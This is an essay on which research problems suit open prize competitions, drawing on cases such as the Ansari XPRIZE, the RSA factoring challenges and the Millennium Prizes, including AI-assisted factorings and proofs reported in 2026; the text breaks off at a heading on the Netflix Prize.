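# What makes a research problem winnable by open prize competition

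## What a prize competition pays for, and when it suits a problem

An inducement prize is money promised in advance to whoever achieves a stated result, unlike an award such as the Nobel Prize, which honours work already done. Governments have offered such prizes for centuries. In 1714 the British government offered £20,000 for a practical way to find a ship's longitude at sea to within 30 miles, and John Harrison, a Yorkshire clockmaker, developed the marine chronometer in response. Prizes later lost ground to patents and research grants but came back in the 1990s, according to Challenge Works (2026), a British organisation that designs and runs them. More than 100 US federal agencies have held nearly 1,300 prize competitions since 2010, according to the *Prize and challenge toolkit* (2026), a US General Services Administration manual for officials considering one.

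Funders distinguish push funding, which pays for research in advance, usually through a grant or a contract, from pull funding, which pays for results once they exist. An inducement prize is the simplest form of pull funding. Suppose a charity has $100,000 and wants a paper strip that detects arsenic in well water. It can give the money to one laboratory, or promise it to the first team whose strip passes a set test. If it funds a laboratory that fails, the charity loses $100,000 and the scientists have still drawn their salaries. If it offers a prize, five teams might spend $20,000 each. If one of them succeeds, it comes out $80,000 ahead and the other four each lose $20,000. If nobody succeeds, the charity keeps its $100,000 and the teams lose everything they spent.

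A prize moves the risk of failure from the funder to the entrants. GSA says the risk shifts "almost entirely to the innovator" and warns that this can narrow the field to people who can afford not to win. Many organisers reduce entrants' risk by adding some push funding. The modern Longitude Prize, which opened in 2014, offered a grand prize of £8 million for a quick test that doctors could use to determine whether a patient needs antibiotics. It gave promising teams three rounds of seed money before awarding the grand prize.

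Prizes also cost funders more than they appear to. Someone has to write the rules, find entrants and test their submissions, and GSA tells agencies to expect these running costs to match or exceed the purse in some contests. The funder pays only for success in the case of the purse, but has to cover the running costs even if nobody wins.

A prize mainly spares the funder from having to pick a winner beforehand. The economist Michael Kremer and colleagues pointed out that applicants for applied research grants know more about their own chances than the funder does, and have every reason to exaggerate them. A prize lets people who believe in their approach bet on it. But the funder needs other information instead. In Brian Wright's 1983 economic model, which Challenge Works summarises, prizes and patents work better than research contracts when the cost of the research is uncertain, but prizes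 work better than patents only when the funder has a good idea of what the invention would cost and what it would be worth to society. A funder who knows neither has no sound basis for setting the purse, which affects who enters and how hard they try.

### The rule that decides who wins

Every prize has a win condition, the published rule that decides whether an entry earns the money. Some prizes go to the first entrant to reach a fixed target. Others go to whoever has come closest by a deadline, sometimes with a minimum standard below which nobody wins. The modern Longitude Prize set a fixed target, a device that could show in under an hour whether an infection was bacterial or viral. Its organisers did not know whether anyone would reach that target, and the contest stayed open for almost a decade before the company Sysmex Astrego won in 2024.

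That rule takes one sentence to state, but deciding whether a device met it took extensive trials in doctors' surgeries. The verification cost, meaning the time, money and expertise needed for such a decision, varies enormously between problems. Checking an answer can be far easier than producing one. Anybody can try a combination on a safe in a few seconds, though finding the combination may take days. In *AI safety prizes*, Oscar Delaney, posting as OscarD (2026), contrasts mathematical proofs, which are much easier to verify than to find, with policy work, where it is harder to tell that an idea is good than to come up with it. A panel of experts can still judge policy ideas, but this takes up the experts' time, and entrants who can guess the panel's tastes will write to suit them.

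An easy test for choosing a winner is of little use if it measures the wrong thing. The National Research Council's *Innovation Inducement Prizes at the National Science Foundation* (2007) distinguishes a contest's goal from its objective, which funders easily confuse. The goal is the benefit to society, such as less pollution, and the objective is the concrete achievement that wins the money, such as a harmless substitute for one polluting chemical. The council's committee thought the hardest intellectual part of designing a contest was finding an objective that could stand in for real success.

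When the stand-in for what the funder wants is a number, it is called a proxy metric. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people earn rewards for scoring well on it. For example, hospital managers whose bonuses depend on a short waiting list can shorten it by making it harder to join. OscarD warns that "people will Goodhart you!" if you attach a large prize to a bad win condition.

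A prize rule can miss its goal even when nobody cheats. In a lecture that looked forward to nanotechnology, the physicist Richard Feynman offered $1,000 for a working electric motor below a certain tiny size. He assumed that a motor so small would require a new technique, but the next year an engineer built one with conventional tools and collected the money. *Unlocking Smart Data* (2023), a literature review by Challenge Works and DeepSeer for the British government, presents this as a case where the target wasn't ambitious enough.

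### Six conditions

Advice to funders about which problems suit a prize overlaps a good deal. Put together, it comes to six conditions:

1. The funder can state the goal without naming the method.
2. Success costs less to check than to achieve.
3. The rule is hard to satisfy without doing the real work.
4. The organiser can recognise partial results.
5. Many people might succeed, and the funder does not know who they are.
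6. Entrants can do the work in public.

Most of this was already in the advice that the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, gave the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 2007. Congress had told NSF, which mainly gives grants to university scientists, to start offering prizes and to ask the Academies how. The council liked that a prize could focus many separate efforts on one aim while leaving the method open. It recommended topics with a relatively objective test of success and an objective that could plausibly substitute for success in the market. It also wanted goals that could be reached in about two to ten years, with tools available to a wide range of people and without classified information. For especially hard contests, it suggested paying for intermediate achievements as well. "There are no experts on this today", the council wrote of choosing prize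 topics, and it offered its account of the strengths and limits of prizes as hypotheses for NSF to test.

Later sources mostly repeat the core criteria, each with its own emphasis. At a 2019 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020), Barbara Kowatsch, who had worked on prizes at the European Commission, said the Commission's tests were that a topic be easy to explain, achievable in reasonable time, open to many approaches and verifiable against objective standards. Challenge Works' *A Guide to Challenge Prizes* (2026) calls for a well-defined problem, a benefit from opening it to a wide pool of people, and incentives strong enough to attract them and speed up progress. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Prize Competitions*, a short playbook for donors, adds that if only a few people could solve the problem, a contest may not be worth the overhead and a grant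 or contract fits better.

OscarD, writing about AI safety, proposes similar tests. A prize works well when it is hard to predict who will win, when a solution is easy to verify and when publicity helps, but it suits sensitive subjects poorly. The essay also recommends paying for partial results, and even for promising failures, if the team shares what it found. Otherwise, rival teams waste effort duplicating each other's partial progress.

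Some of the six conditions matter more than others. If only three laboratories could do the work, a prize is an awkward substitute for a grant, but the funder still gets the result. If nobody can recognise partial results, the contest may run for years without visible progress and still succeed. A rule that entrants can satisfy without doing the real work is much worse, because the funder then pays the full prize and gets nothing it wanted.

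### Where the advice conflicts

The sources disagree about how exact the test must be. The National Research Council preferred measured outcomes to expert judgement, and preferred rewarding the first entrant to reach a fixed target over comparing entries at a deadline. GSA asks only that an agency have some way to select winners, which need not be quantitative. Challenge Works reports that paying the best entry at the deadline is the more common design in practice. Part of the explanation is that the first two conditions are in tension. When entrants have more freedom over method, their entries vary more, and it is harder to write one measurement that treats them all fairly. The 2007 committee acknowledged that objective measurement might not be feasible where the range of possible solutions was broad.

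Sources also disagree about whether the funder must know the goal at all. *The craft of incentive prize design*, a guide by the consultancy Deloitte, describes designers who use prizes to pursue goals that nobody can specify in advance, and calls this a higher-risk, higher-reward strategy. GSA seems to take both sides. Its test of whether a problem is "prizable" begins with a precise definition, yet it recommends "ideation" contests for topics that are hard to define. These two pieces of advice conflict less than they seem to, because an ideation contest pays for proposals, and even good proposals can leave the original problem unsolved.

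Sources disagree more sharply about whether prizes encourage sharing. The National Research Council expected prizes to inhibit the exchange of information while a contest runs, whereas a grant can require researchers to share. OscarD agrees. But Hoyt Battey of the US Department of Energy told the National Academies workshop that prizes suit cases where the funder wants competitors to cooperate and share. The research that Challenge Works and DeepSeer collected is mixed. In one laboratory experiment, simulated innovation prizes made people less willing to cooperate. But a study of the 2005 driverless vehicle race run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, found that researchers who took part wrote with more co-authors for years afterwards. Both findings could be true, since rivals may hide their results during a contest but still meet new collaborators through it.

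Challenge Works also wants to see a path to adoption, ideally with customers waiting, because prize money will not sustain an invention forever. Zorina Khan, an economist at Bowdoin College and the workshop's main sceptic, thought prizes did the most good for activities that the market does not drive. Khan also complained more broadly that prizes leave decisions about value to administrators and panels, without transparency or any process for correcting errors. For a research problem with no obvious customer, Khan's view of where prizes work best is more useful, and a route to market is a poor test of whether the problem suits a prize.

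The National Research Council suspected that prizes suit basic research less well than grants do. Challenge Works and DeepSeer give the usual reason, that a goal fixed in advance leaves no room for a discovery nobody was looking for. This is a good argument against using prizes to explore a new field, but a weaker one against a prize for one stated question within a field, where researchers already agree on what would count as an answer.

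Much of this guidance comes from organisations that run prizes or advise on them, and one of these, Challenge Works, concedes that robust evidence for the effect of prizes is scarce. The conditions are therefore best read as reasoned expectations to check against what happened in particular contests.

### Alignment, and five cases

OscarD applies these tests to AI alignment, among other subjects, and doubts that anyone can yet specify a solution in enough detail for a technical prize. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers and users intend. It includes finding out whether a system that behaves well in tests would still behave well when the stakes are real and nobody is checking.

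Five competitions or families of competitions outside alignment illustrate the conditions. XPRIZE, an American foundation, pays for physical demonstrations, and became known for offering $10 million for a privately funded crewed spacecraft that could reach an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. Mathematical prizes, such as the seven $1 million Millennium Prizes that the Clay Mathematics Institute established in 2000, pay for solutions to stated problems. The Netflix Prize offered $1 million to whoever could improve the company's film recommendation algorithm by 10%. The ARC Prize rewards AI systems that solve unfamiliar puzzles after seeing only a few examples of each. The Vesuvius Challenge pays people to recover text from X-ray scans of papyrus scrolls that the eruption of AD 79 turned to charcoal and that are too fragile to open.

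## Choosing a target: XPRIZE and physical demonstrations

XPRIZE founder Peter Diamandis wanted ordinary people to be able to buy a trip to space. A contest to "make space travel affordable" would be impossible to judge, because the goal doesn't specify how affordable, for whom or by when. In 1996 XPRIZE instead offered $10 million for a feat with a clear pass or fail, which was to fly the same privately funded, three-person craft to 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. The contest was renamed the Ansari XPRIZE in 2004, after the family that sponsored it. Diamandis (2004), in *Prepared Statement by Peter Diamandis at a House Science Committee Hearing*, told Congress that writing the rules was more than 80% of the battle, and that badly written rules would attract no entries or, worse, trivial solutions.

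### The Ansari rule, clause by clause

The 100-kilometre altitude requirement ruled out balloons and very high aeroplane flights. It was also well above 50 miles (80 kilometres), the height at which the US Air Force awarded astronaut wings, so nobody could dispute that the winner had reached space. The organisers did not set the requirement higher partly because a craft that falls from a much greater altitude needs exotic heat shielding.

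Many people thought the prize should require reaching orbit, which is far harder because the craft must also travel sideways at nearly eight kilometres per second. A kilogram gains about one megajoule of energy when lifted to 100 kilometres and more than 30 when put into low orbit. Diamandis (2009), in *Using Incentive Prizes to Drive Creativity, Innovation and Breakthroughs*, put the ratio at 50 and thought an orbital prize might never have been won. He was probably right about the prize. In 2004 the hotel entrepreneur Robert Bigelow offered $50 million for a private American craft that could carry a crew to orbit, and the offer expired in 2010 without a test flight.

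The crew clause excluded a one-seat stunt rocket, which would have been cheaper to build but could never have carried a paying passenger. Diamandis told Congress that XPRIZE asked for three seats so that the winning craft could most easily start earning money. A team could still fly one pilot and carry ballast in place of the other two people, so the rules set the total load at 270 kilograms to prevent teams from flying a token load in a craft with no room for passengers. According to UPI (2004), the allowance of 90 kilograms per person was meant to cover helmets, protective clothing, escape systems and life support. The craft also needed room for adults up to 188 centimetres tall, according to HowStuffWorks' *Behind the X Prize*.

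The XPRIZE required a second flight within two weeks, so a team couldn't win with a single-use rocket. The deadline was a proxy for low cost, since a team with so little time can spend only on fuel and a limited amount of labour. But a rich team might have rebuilt most of its ship in two weeks, so another rule let teams replace no more than 10% of the craft's mass between flights, excluding propellant. Although the contest was meant to make space travel cheap, no rule measured the price of a seat.

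XPRIZE barred government money and any launch vehicle that a team had substantially developed under a government contract. Without this funding clause, the easiest solution would have been for a space agency to enter with technology it already had, since governments had been sending people above 100 kilometres since the 1960s. Walker (2002), in *Learning from the X-Prize Experience*, thought the clause was short-sighted, because a company could lose its place by accepting an open NASA contract that left it in full control of its design, while a rival could get government-funded technology indirectly through a corporate sponsor. The objection has some force, because this was the only clause about who paid for the craft rather than what it could do. It kept out NASA, but it may also have kept out some small companies of the kind XPRIZE wanted.

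The entrants decided everything else. Twenty-six teams from seven countries registered, and their plans included a flying saucer and rockets launched from a carrier aircraft, a helium balloon or an ocean barge.

How much the teams spent is less certain. Diamandis told Congress in July 2004 that they had spent more than $50 million, but XPRIZE now puts the figure at $100 million. Diamandis's 2009 paper also gives $100 million, in an appendix of notes from Wikipedia. The total certainly exceeded the purse, since the winning team's backer, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, had alone put in roughly $25 million. AVweb's *SpaceShipOne, Ansari X Prize Winner* reported that he would recover about 40% of that.

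### Checking a flight

Rick Searfoss, a former space shuttle commander, served as chief judge for a small honorarium. His work began months before the flights. UPI described negotiations with the leading team, run by aircraft designer Burt Rutan, over what counted as safety gear and which instruments would record the altitude. The judges accounted for the passenger load to the gram. They gave partial credit for a removable nosecap because the pilot could escape through it, and they planned to watch the craft around the clock between its two flights.

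Rutan's SpaceShipOne had already passed 100 kilometres in June 2004, but IEEE Spectrum's *X Prize Update* noted that it flew without the weight of two passengers, so that flight could not have counted. On 29 September it carried the full load to 102.9 kilometres. That was less than 3% above the 100-kilometre threshold, so a 3% measurement error could have changed the result. The organisers combined radar readings from a nearby Air Force base with data from an onboard recorder. Five days later SpaceShipOne reached about 112 kilometres and won the prize.

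All this was still far cheaper than building a spacecraft. The judges needed to know the craft's load and altitude, what the team had replaced, and whether the pilot returned safely. They did not need to evaluate the design or even understand it. This is the main attraction of a physical demonstration, which works best when a trusted way to measure the result already exists.

XPRIZE's $2 million Ocean Health competition asked for better sensors of seawater acidity. *The Power of Incentive Prize Competitions*, by Frangione, Bravo and Wander, describes separate tracks for accuracy and affordability, with trials at depths of up to 3,000 metres. With two tracks, XPRIZE did not have to decide how to weigh accuracy against price. Sunburst Sensors, a small company from Montana, won both tracks, ahead of an industry leader in the accuracy track.

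Frangione and colleagues, who were XPRIZE staff, think prizes are especially good for engineering challenges and share the National Research Council's doubts about using them for basic research. They point out that the Ansari teams mostly had to combine known technology in new ways. Physicists already knew that a craft could reach 100 kilometres, and governments had done it, but nobody knew whether a small private team could do it on a private budget.

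### Three ways to miss

Diamandis's 2009 paper advises setting a target that somebody will reach in three to eight years. A prize won sooner was probably too easy, and after eight years most people lose interest. The Ansari prize took a little over eight years to win. Since then, some XPRIZE targets have been reached in under three years, and others were not reached within eight.

The Google Lunar XPRIZE, which opened in September 2007, was too hard for its deadline. It offered $30 million in all, including $20 million for the first private team to land a robot on the Moon, drive it 500 metres and send back video. The original rules cut the grand prize to $15 million after 2012 and ended the contest after 2014, but XPRIZE extended the deadline several times, SpaceNews (2018) reported. In January 2018 XPRIZE announced that none of the five remaining teams would launch by the final deadline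 of 31 March, and the grand prize went unclaimed. It blamed "the difficulties of fundraising, technical and regulatory challenges". Weeks earlier, one finalist, the Israeli team SpaceIL, had been trying to raise another $30 million, more than the grand prize. SpaceIL later launched its lander, which crashed on the Moon in April 2019.

The contest still had some value. XPRIZE paid out more than $6 million for milestones, and by its count the teams and their parent companies raised more than $300 million. It is hard to say how much of that the prize attracted. Bob Richards, the chief executive of the finalist Moon Express, called the competition a "sweetener" and said it had never been the business case. XPRIZE also argued that if every one of its competitions had a winner, it would not be audacious enough. That is a reasonable policy for a whole set of prizes, but it doesn't justify any particular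 target, since the same argument could be used to defend an impossible one.

DARPA responded better when no vehicle finished its 2004 desert race for driverless cars. It doubled the prize to $2 million and ran the race again the next year, when five vehicles finished, according to Renaissance Philanthropy. The first race showed how far the technology still had to go, and teams could try again within months. Moon missions are too slow and expensive to repeat that quickly. A funder who wants a second chance should choose a feat that entrants have the time and money to attempt more than once.

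The Archon Genomics XPRIZE had the opposite problem, at least in part. In 2006 XPRIZE offered $10 million to the first team to sequence 100 human genomes within 30 days, for no more than $10,000 each and with at most one error per million DNA bases. The cost of sequencing then fell so fast that XPRIZE lowered the limit to $1,000 per genome. Only two teams entered the revised contest, according to Drug Discovery News' *X Prize Foundation nixes genetics-oriented prize*. XPRIZE cancelled it in August 2013, a few weeks before it was due to start, the first time it had cancelled a competition.

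Diamandis said innovation had outpaced the genomics prize. He wrote in HuffPost that an XPRIZE can fail because its finish line is too hard or not hard enough. XPRIZE now says that by 2013 the industry had exceeded the original benchmarks and that it cancelled the contest "rather than shift the goalposts". But it had already shifted them once, when it cut the cost limit. A news report from the time, reproduced in Fight Aging!'s *Genomics X Prize Cancelled* (2013), said sequencing was still some way from the accuracy target, so although companies had beaten the cost target, they had apparently not met the one for accuracy. Customers were already paying for cheaper genomes, which gave companies a reason to cut costs without a prize. XPRIZE might have done better to drop the cost target and pay for accuracy alone. Frangione and colleagues now list a thriving market with well-funded players among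 the circumstances where a prize may be the wrong tool.

The Qualcomm Tricorder XPRIZE set too many requirements at once. It offered $10 million for a handheld device that consumers could use to diagnose 15 health conditions and track their vital signs. Thirty teams were competing in April 2014 (Frangione, 2014, *Prizes to Spur Innovation and Technology Breakthroughs*), but none had met every requirement when the contest ended in April 2017. XPRIZE paid about $2.5 million to the best performer, Final Frontier Medical Devices, and $1 million to the runner-up, Dynamical Biomarkers Group.

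Long lists of requirements are harder to satisfy than they look. If a device has a 90% chance of passing each of 15 independent tests, its chance of passing all of them is only about one in five. A team can build something impressive and still fail the contest. The organiser must then either pay nothing for useful work or pay for something that falls short of the published target. It helps to settle this in the rules, before anyone knows which team would benefit. XPRIZE did so in its 2011 contest for cleaning up oil spills, which had three prizes and a minimum standard. Only two teams met the standard, and XPRIZE did not award the third prize.

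### When measurement is the hard part

Removal of carbon dioxide from the air is much harder for judges to check than the flight of a spacecraft, which they can track with radar. In 2021 XPRIZE opened a $100 million competition for carbon dioxide removal, funded by Elon Musk's foundation. Finalists had to remove at least 1,000 tonnes in a year, in a form that would stay out of the atmosphere for at least a century, and show how their method could grow to a vastly larger scale.

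The 1,000 tonnes had to be a net figure. A team that captures 1,200 tonnes but emits 250 from its quarry, machines and lorries has removed 950 tonnes and fails. If the uncertainty in the captured amount is 10%, or 120 tonnes either way, judges cannot tell from the measurement whether the team passed.

In April 2025 XPRIZE awarded the $50 million grand prize to Mati Carbon, which spreads crushed basalt on small farms in India. The rock reacts with rainwater and carbon dioxide to form dissolved bicarbonate, which drains away and can end up in the sea. Scientists have to infer how much of the rock has reacted from soil and water samples, because there is no captured gas to weigh. Another prizewinner, Vaulted Deep, injects organic waste deep underground, where it cannot release its carbon into the air by rotting. The carbon it stores is easier to measure, because the company can weigh the waste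 and test its carbon content before burying it.

Durability raises a different problem. A four-year contest is too short to observe whether carbon stays stored for a hundred years, so the judges had to use chemistry and geology to predict whether entries would meet that part of the win condition. The predictions may be very good, since chemists understand bicarbonate well, but the contest could not test them the way a second flight tested whether SpaceShipOne was reusable. A prize for anything that has to last or stay safe has the same problem, because the organiser can only observe behaviour during the contest and needs a theory to predict what happens afterwards.

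### Did the Ansari prize change spaceflight?

XPRIZE greatly overstates the Ansari prize's effect when it credits the prize with igniting a commercial space industry worth $469 billion and paving the way for companies such as SpaceX and Blue Origin. Slides that Diamandis presented in March 2004, months before anyone won, list SpaceX among existing space companies, separately from the X Prize teams. They also show 15 companies selling launches on expendable rockets, and 15 to 25 commercial satellite launches a year. The industry already existed, and most of its revenue has come from satellites, which have little to do with carrying three people to 100 kilometres and back. SpaceX first flew astronauts to orbit in 2020, under a NASA contract.

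Space tourism is the fairer test of the prize, because the rules were written to bring it about. Richard Branson's company Virgin Galactic licensed SpaceShipOne's technology. Rutan wrote in *Flying High* that Branson was investing about $100 million and that commercial flights might begin by the end of the decade. Diamandis's slides cited a forecast of 13,000 passengers a year by 2020. Virgin Galactic began commercial flights in 2023, almost 19 years after the prize was won. The first reached 85.1 kilometres, below the altitude the prize required.

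The delay suggests that the rules left out the hardest part, which was building a craft that could fly tourists hundreds of times, safely and at a price they would pay. SpaceShipOne showed that a private craft could make two flights with a highly skilled test pilot. Rutan wrote that a tourist business would take major technological breakthroughs. Diamandis had told Congress not to expect prize-winning technology to be safe, only different and full of potential. By that standard the prize succeeded. But the requirements for three seats and a two-week turnaround, which were supposed to make the winner commercially useful, turned out to be weak proxies for commercial viability.

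It is also unclear how much the prize contributed to SpaceShipOne. Walker, who interviewed American and Canadian teams two years before the win, concluded that most had not entered for the money and that the prize was more likely to reward innovation than encourage it. The teams did value the publicity and legitimacy, which helped them find sponsors. But according to HowStuffWorks, many of the competing companies formed after XPRIZE announced the contest. Rutan said at the contest's launch in 1996 that he had never been so creative as when he was chasing the prize. He later wrote, though, that by the mid-1990s he had concluded that waiting for NASA would not work and he would have to start something himself, so he might well have built a spacecraft anyway. The prize probably brought some teams into existence and gave Rutan a specific target and a deadline. It deserves some credit for Virgin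 Galactic, but very little for the satellite and orbital launch businesses that make up most of the industry XPRIZE claims.

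## Results that can be checked cheaply: proofs and factorisations

The Ansari judges needed radar, a flight recorder and months of negotiation to decide whether one spacecraft had won, but some mathematical results can be checked with a single multiplication. For example, 3,337 is the product of two primes (whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves). You could find them by dividing 3,337 by each prime in turn, starting with 2, until the fifteenth, 47, divides it exactly and gives 71. Anyone can then confirm the answer by multiplying 47 by 71.

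Finding a number's prime factors becomes much harder relative to checking them as the number gets larger. A 270-digit number with two prime factors of equal length has factors of about 135 digits each, and there are far too many primes of that size to try one by one. The best known methods avoid most of that search but still take years of computing time. A laptop can check the answer by multiplying the two factors in well under a second. According to MathWorld, an online encyclopedia, practical encryption systems rely on this asymmetry. In RSA, one of the most widely used, the public key includes the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can recover the primes can read the messages.

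Anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying the factors, however the entrant found them. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X and announced that it divided RSA-260, a famous unfactored number. Lu said he had used "good old paper and pencil", perhaps as a joke. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported that he had seemingly not used AI, and suggested that he might have tested primes at random. Later accounts, including kjfriedo's report for the Czech site Root.cz, credited graphics processors and AI agents. The conflicting accounts did not affect the result, because anyone could divide RSA-260 by Lu's number and find no remainder.

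An entrant also can't satisfy such a rule except by finding the factors or stealing them. RSA Laboratories, which published RSA-260, guarded against theft by generating its numbers on a computer with no network connection and then destroying the hard drive. It didn't need to keep the factors because it could check an entry without them.

### Prizes for factoring

RSA Laboratories opened its Factoring Challenge in 1991 to encourage research into how hard factoring is, which determines how long an encryption key must be. Arjen Lenstra factored the smallest number on the list, with 100 digits, within two weeks. In 2001 the company added a new series, with prizes from $10,000 for a number of 576 binary digits (bits) to $200,000 for one of 2,048 bits. The series also had intermediate targets, and each number entrants factored showed how much the methods had improved.

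Entrants had won only two prizes from the new series when the company closed the challenge in 2007. Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored* quotes the company's explanation that the industry now had "a considerably more advanced understanding" of how strong common algorithms were. The unclaimed $200,000 prize for factoring a 2,048-bit number had always been weak evidence of that strength, because anyone who could do it could probably have made far more money by keeping the method secret.

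People kept factoring the numbers without prize money. A team factored the 768-bit number in 2009, two years after its $50,000 prize ended. In 2020 another team factored RSA-250, which has 829 bits. Schneier (2020), in *RSA-250 Factored*, reports that the computation took roughly 2,700 core-years, equivalent to one processor core running for 2,700 years, spread over tens of thousands of machines.

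That record stood until September 2026, when people using AI coding agents broke it twice in 16 days (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). Lu factored RSA-260, which has 862 bits, and then Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored the 896-bit number with the company's model Claude. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, and the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Weis's announcement, *RSA-896* (2026), consists of one sentence, the number and its two factors, which is enough to check the result. A reader can check the last three digits on a pocket calculator. The factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391.

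RSA-896 once carried a prize of $75,000. Lu estimated that factoring the smaller RSA-260 used 13.5 GPU-years, worth about $400,000 at market prices, though the work ran on spare capacity. At the same rate, Weis's computation would have cost nearly $900,000, about 12 times the old prize. A public list of exact targets and access to idle machines were enough for both men to do the work without a prize.

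### Why a proof is harder to check

Checking a factorisation takes one operation, multiplication. A proof is a chain of steps, possibly thousands, and one bad step can ruin it. Mathematicians also write for other specialists and leave out steps they expect the reader to fill in, so a referee has to decide whether each gap is routine or fatal. Checking a proof is still much easier than finding it, but it can occupy scarce experts for months or years.

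The Clay Mathematics Institute leaves most of the checking to other people. It set no time limit for solving its seven problems, but under its board's 2018 *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, nobody can submit a solution directly to the Institute. The solver must publish it in a refereed outlet of worldwide repute, wait at least two years, and see it gain general acceptance among mathematicians. To judge acceptance, the Institute may consider papers and conferences about the solution and awards for it. If these conditions are met, the Institute decides whether to appoint a committee of at least three people, including two experts in the field, to examine the proof.

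This arrangement costs the Institute little, but few other funders could copy it. The rules assume that a plausible solution will be "effectively unmissable", which is true of problems that mathematicians have cared about for decades. A funder offering $50,000 for an obscure lemma can't expect experts around the world to spend two years checking it unpaid.

The Institute has awarded only one Millennium Prize, under an earlier version of the rules. In 2002 the Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman began posting a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which concerns the shape of three-dimensional spaces. His papers were terse, and other mathematicians wrote out the details in accounts hundreds of pages long. The Institute announced the prize in 2010, more than seven years after the first posting (Naru News, *What are the Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026), and Perelman turned down the money.

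Perelman never sent the papers to a journal, so a strict reading of the publication requirement could have excluded a correct proof. The 2018 rules let the Institute relax its conditions on where a solution is published if experts advise that the published solution is probably correct. Perelman also objected that the American mathematician Richard Hamilton, who developed the method behind the proof, deserved as much credit. The current rules allow the Institute to include the author of crucial earlier work in an award. Checking the steps can show that a proof is correct, but the Institute must still decide who deserves the prize.

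### What a computer-checked proof settles

Mathematicians can now use a computer to check the steps of a proof. They write the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the accepted axioms and rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, nobody needs to read the steps to know that the theorem follows.

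On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis in this way. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes up to a given point can differ from a standard estimate. The proof came as about 17 million lines of code with no paper, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). A person reading one line a second without a break would need more than six months to finish it. Yet the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which support Lean and its main library of formal mathematics, endorsed it the next day.

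AI has now solved two Millennium problems within a few months. In September, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that mathematicians at OpenAI had solved the Navier-Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up". The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) welcomed the news and described the institute's evaluation process as "deliberately unhurried".

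The Institute has not announced a prize decision on either problem. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026, it called the Riemann announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" and noted that the proof had been formally verified. But it expected the journey from there to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. It acknowledged that its rules were written when formal verification was far less developed, but held that their principles, which concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", remained valid.

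Under the current rules, Alpöge faces a long wait. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reported that he posted the proof on his personal website. Because that is not a refereed outlet, the two-year waiting period hasn't started. The Institute can relax its conditions for an outlet, but it can't relax the wait.

A two-year wait was a sensible safeguard when only a few people could follow a proof and an error might go unnoticed. It is less useful as a test of correctness when a computer has checked every step. The Institute's remaining argument is that it wanted the problems to lead mathematicians to new structures and methods, and 17 million unexplained lines have so far given them few of these. In the National Research Council's terms, a proof was the objective and understanding was the goal. The distinction hardly mattered in mathematics for more than a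 century, because anyone who found a proof had to understand it first. A funder who wants an explanation as well as an answer should now include it in the win condition.

### Whether the formal statement is the right one

Once a computer has checked a proof, people need only confirm that the formal theorem is the one they wanted proved. To do this, they read the statement, the definitions it depends on and any assumptions the proof adds. This is a small task for the Riemann hypothesis, because the definitions are standard and Lean's library has contained a formal statement for years. It can be much harder for a new problem.

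A formal statement can differ from the problem it is meant to express. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0, and a formula copied from paper may change meaning. The error can also come from the original wording. In late 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a computer-checked solution to problem 124 on a public list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Erdős had described the problem in three papers, and in two of them he left out a condition, which made the question much easier. The formal version lacked the condition too. Lean had checked the proof correctly, but Boris Alexeev, the mathematician who ran Aristotle, acknowledged that it had solved a different version of the problem from the one intended.

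If a large prize had been attached to that formal statement, the organiser would have had to pay for the easy version or argue about what Erdős meant. The Millennium rules provide for a similar case, in which someone finds a counterexample to one of the conjectures but the problem survives once mathematicians reword it or exclude a special case. The Institute may then pay a small sum from other funds and leave the $1 million in place. Organisers can also look for such flaws before they offer any money, by running AI systems on the draft statement. If a system finds a two-page proof of a supposedly deep conjecture, the organiser should check the statement for mistakes.

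### When machines do the searching

People can use AI to attack a problem at scale when the problem is stated exactly and solutions are easy to check. The system can make thousands of failed attempts without anyone having to read them, because the checker rejects them automatically. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science whose main results had not advanced for at least a decade. It put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem, but Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If it solved only one in 50 of the problems it tried, each solution would have cost up to $100,000, which is still only a tenth of a Millennium Prize.

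AI has also settled two of the six Millennium problems that were still open at the start of 2026. It found a counterexample for Navier-Stokes, showing that solutions to the equations can break down in some cases, and it proved the Riemann hypothesis, which covers infinitely many cases.

These results weaken the case for offering large prizes to find proofs. A prize meant to draw years of human effort may go to whoever first spends a few thousand dollars on computing, or to an AI company that would have tried the problem anyway. More of the difficulty now lies in choosing a question worth answering and stating it correctly. The Millennium problems were unusually ready for machines because mathematicians had already spent years, sometimes more than a century, working out exactly what to ask. Few other fields have as many precise questions. AI alignment theory does not, since its researchers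 still disagree about basic definitions.

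## Scoring entries on hidden data: the Netflix Prize

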